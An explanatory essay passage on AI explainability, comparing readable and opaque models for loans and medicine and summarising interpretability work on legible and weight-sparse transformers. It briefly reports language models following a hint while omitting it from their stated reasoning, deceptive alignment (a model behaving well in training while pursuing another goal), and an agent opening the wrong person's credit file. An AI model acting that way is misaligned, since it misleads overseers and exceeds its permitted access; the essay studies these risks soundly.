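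A rule that people can read may still be unfair. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes a simple algorithm that assigned exam grades to students in England partly on their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. Students understood the rule well enough to protest against it, whereas the refused applicant would first have to find out what the rule was.

### People misreport their reasons too

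In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked the shoppers why, no one mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Similarly, language models can follow a hint and leave it out of their reasoning.

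*AI in Cardiac Imaging* calls the human brain a black box too, and notes that medicine has accepted its decisions for millennia. It also gives the usual reply, that a patient can question a doctor about a decision. Such a conversation can be useful even if the person who made the decision misreports her original reasons. For example, a loan officer can change her mind when an applicant explains that he moved three times because his employer kept transferring him.

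Unlike an officer, a network also can't lose its job over a bad decision, so the responsibility has to fall on the people who chose it. Rudin objects that companies selling opaque risk scores often escape this responsibility. In her example, a prisoner may serve years too long because of a typing error, while the company that designed the complicated form loses nothing.

When several branches use the same network, its mistakes are more likely to affect the same applicant repeatedly. Suppose every loan officer wrongly refuses 5% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that three officers all refuse the same good applicant is $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. If three branches instead use one network with the same error rate, and always take the more probable output, the applicant gets the same answer at all three, so the chance is 1 in 20. The real difference is smaller because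 officers share some prejudices. And once somebody finds a fault in the network, the lender can correct it everywhere on the same day, which it couldn't do by retraining officers.

### What can stand in for a reason

A lender or hospital without reasons can still collect evidence that the decisions are usually right, and limit the damage when they are wrong.

Testing on realistic cases comes first, but an overall error rate can hide a complete failure on rare ones. If one case in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, a test of 10,000 cases contains about ten of them, and getting all ten wrong lowers the accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Separate error rates for each kind of case would reveal the failure, but only if someone had thought to track that kind. Even ten correct answers would be weak evidence that the system handles such cases reliably. The developer needs about 300 of them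 without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the failure rate for that kind is below 1%, which usually means collecting rare cases on purpose.

Some rare conditions don't appear in the test at all. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a private company's model. Rudin recounts that the model rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders can't tell whether the unusual smoke caused the error, but years of accurate readings on ordinary days would not have ruled out such an error.

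Developers can set a system to pass a case to a person when its top probability is low. This catches cases where the system is uncertain, but not mistakes it makes with high confidence. The horse classifier, for example, was probably most confident when the copyright tag was in the picture.

Human reviewers can supply facts that the system never received, such as the reason for the applicant's moves. They are worse at catching errors in how the system used the form, because "62% refuse" alone gives them no reasoning to check. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act alone, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

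Monitoring can show that a system has got worse since its launch. If staff check 400 decisions a month, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% will usually stand out. But this only works if they can find out which decisions were wrong, and a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could approve a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay, but it would lose money on some of those loans.

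A lender can reconsider a loan it refused, while a hospital can't undo months of missed treatment. But someone usually has to complain before the lender will look again, and an applicant who gets no reason is unlikely to spot a mistake. Brookings therefore recommends independent audits and clearer liability alongside explanations.

All these safeguards judge a system by its behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that such measures are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Someone would have to look inside the network to detect that, which is easier if its designers planned for it.

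### A transformer with readable units

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, builds a language model from units that each have a fixed logical meaning. An ordinary neuron usually has no single meaning, because of superposition, but each of Oskin's MLP units starts from two detectors:

$$A = \sigma(W_a x), \qquad B = \sigma(W_b x)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $W_a$ and $W_b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The unit outputs either $A \times B$, meaning "A and B", or $A \times (1-B)$, meaning "A without B". If A detects frequent moves at 0.9 and B detects a new job at 0.8, $A \times B$ is 0.72 and $A \times (1-B)$ is 0.18. The information that attention carries between tokens has the same form.

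A detector that gives 0.5 is hard to interpret, so training adds a penalty of $v(1-v)$ for each value $v$, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. At first this ruined the model. Averaged over many tokens, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{var}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of $v$ and var is its variance. A detector that gives 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A detector stuck at 1 also has a penalty of zero, although it conveys nothing. Most of the MLP detectors got stuck, and only 2% remained both decisive and responsive to the input.

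Oskin added another penalty for detectors that barely vary, and let each unit learn how far to behave like an ordinary neuron. The share of good detectors rose to 78% in the MLPs and 50% in attention. A further penalty discouraged detectors from being active together, so fewer duplicated each other. Changing one concept meant editing a median of 562 units without this penalty, whereas the concept was on a single unit with it.

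In one example, the models predict "than" after "The cat is much bigger". In a conventional transformer of the same size, about 1,200 effective contributors produced that token (an effective count gives small contributions less weight than large ones). The new design had about 31, and the penalty on simultaneous activity reduced that to about 15, so most of the reduction came from the design. The largest contributions came from an MLP unit that responds to "longer" and "more", an attention head that attends to "bigger", and another MLP unit that responds to "more", "less" and "weaker". The same three components drove the prediction of "than" in the other comparisons Oskin tried.

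This explanation is much shorter, but it covers only the last step. It lists the units that added directly to the logit of "than", but not what activated them. The list was also short only where MLP units drove the prediction. After "They will never", the contributions were spread over hundreds of components. About 35% of the MLP units had outputs that Oskin could not match to any nameable category, even with a translation fitted to each layer.

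The model has 125 million weights in 12 layers, and each result comes from a single random seed. Oskin reports that it predicts text as well as the conventional model and does slightly better on grammar. Training also became unstable when the new units, in pure form, made up more than about half of an MLP layer, so the final units are blends. Networks may need shared concepts to handle unfamiliar combinations of ideas, and Oskin has not tested whether discouraging those concepts makes the model worse at this.

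### Networks with most connections removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept ordinary neurons but removed nearly all the connections between them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

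The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it while everything else was frozen at its average activity. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One model needed nine connections to close a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detected the opening mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied that information to the end of the text. Deleting a task's circuit made the model much worse at that task.

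Another circuit determined whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. It averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause a wrong answer. The prediction was correct, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a new failure is much better evidence of understanding a network than only explaining known examples.

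Gao and colleagues describe these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the leading systems. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Even the circuits they explained, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, each took a researcher about a day. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two. This might help explain existing systems, though it is again unclear whether the substitute computes the same thing as the original.

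Two later papers take the idea further. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a module of concepts to two families of language model and tests whether, with more computing power, they keep improving at the usual rate and whether they also become easier to interpret. Such tests matter more for commercial use than another small, readable model, because a supplier would want to know the cost of a large model before training it.

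### Choosing a system for the job

For a loan decision based on a table of income, debts and addresses, the lender should try a readable model first. If it is as accurate as the network, the lender has little need for the network and can take the reasons for a refusal directly from the readable model. If applicants also submit letters or bank statements, a language model could extract the figures and leave the decision to the readable model. Staff can check an extracted figure against the document, which is much easier than checking a judgement.

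The case for using deep learning is stronger with medical images. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* cites a 2019 analysis of 25 studies in which deep learning diagnosed patients from images as well as health professionals did. A hospital should test such a system on images from its own machines and have a doctor confirm the findings where possible. Rudin also describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and add up the similarities to reach an answer. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. If one were used on a scan, the doctor could see which past case it matched to a suspicious patch, although how it measured the resemblance would be hard to explain.

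No readable model can yet replace a general chatbot. This matters little for most of a chatbot's uses. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes such low-stakes tasks from those where even one error may be unacceptable. A user can test a chatbot's code by running it, or look up a law it cites, without knowing why it chose those words. Advice about a drug dose needs to be checked against a source outside the chatbot, because the same model may repeat its error if asked again.

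An agent with tools needs limits on what it can do as well as checks on what it writes. The company can give it access only to the files and websites that the task requires, keep logs that the agent can't alter, and ask a person to approve anything irreversible, such as a payment. Ordinary software can enforce these limits with rules that anyone can read. If a program had compared the date of birth on the credit file with the one on the application, the agent that opened another man's file would have had to stop at step 3.
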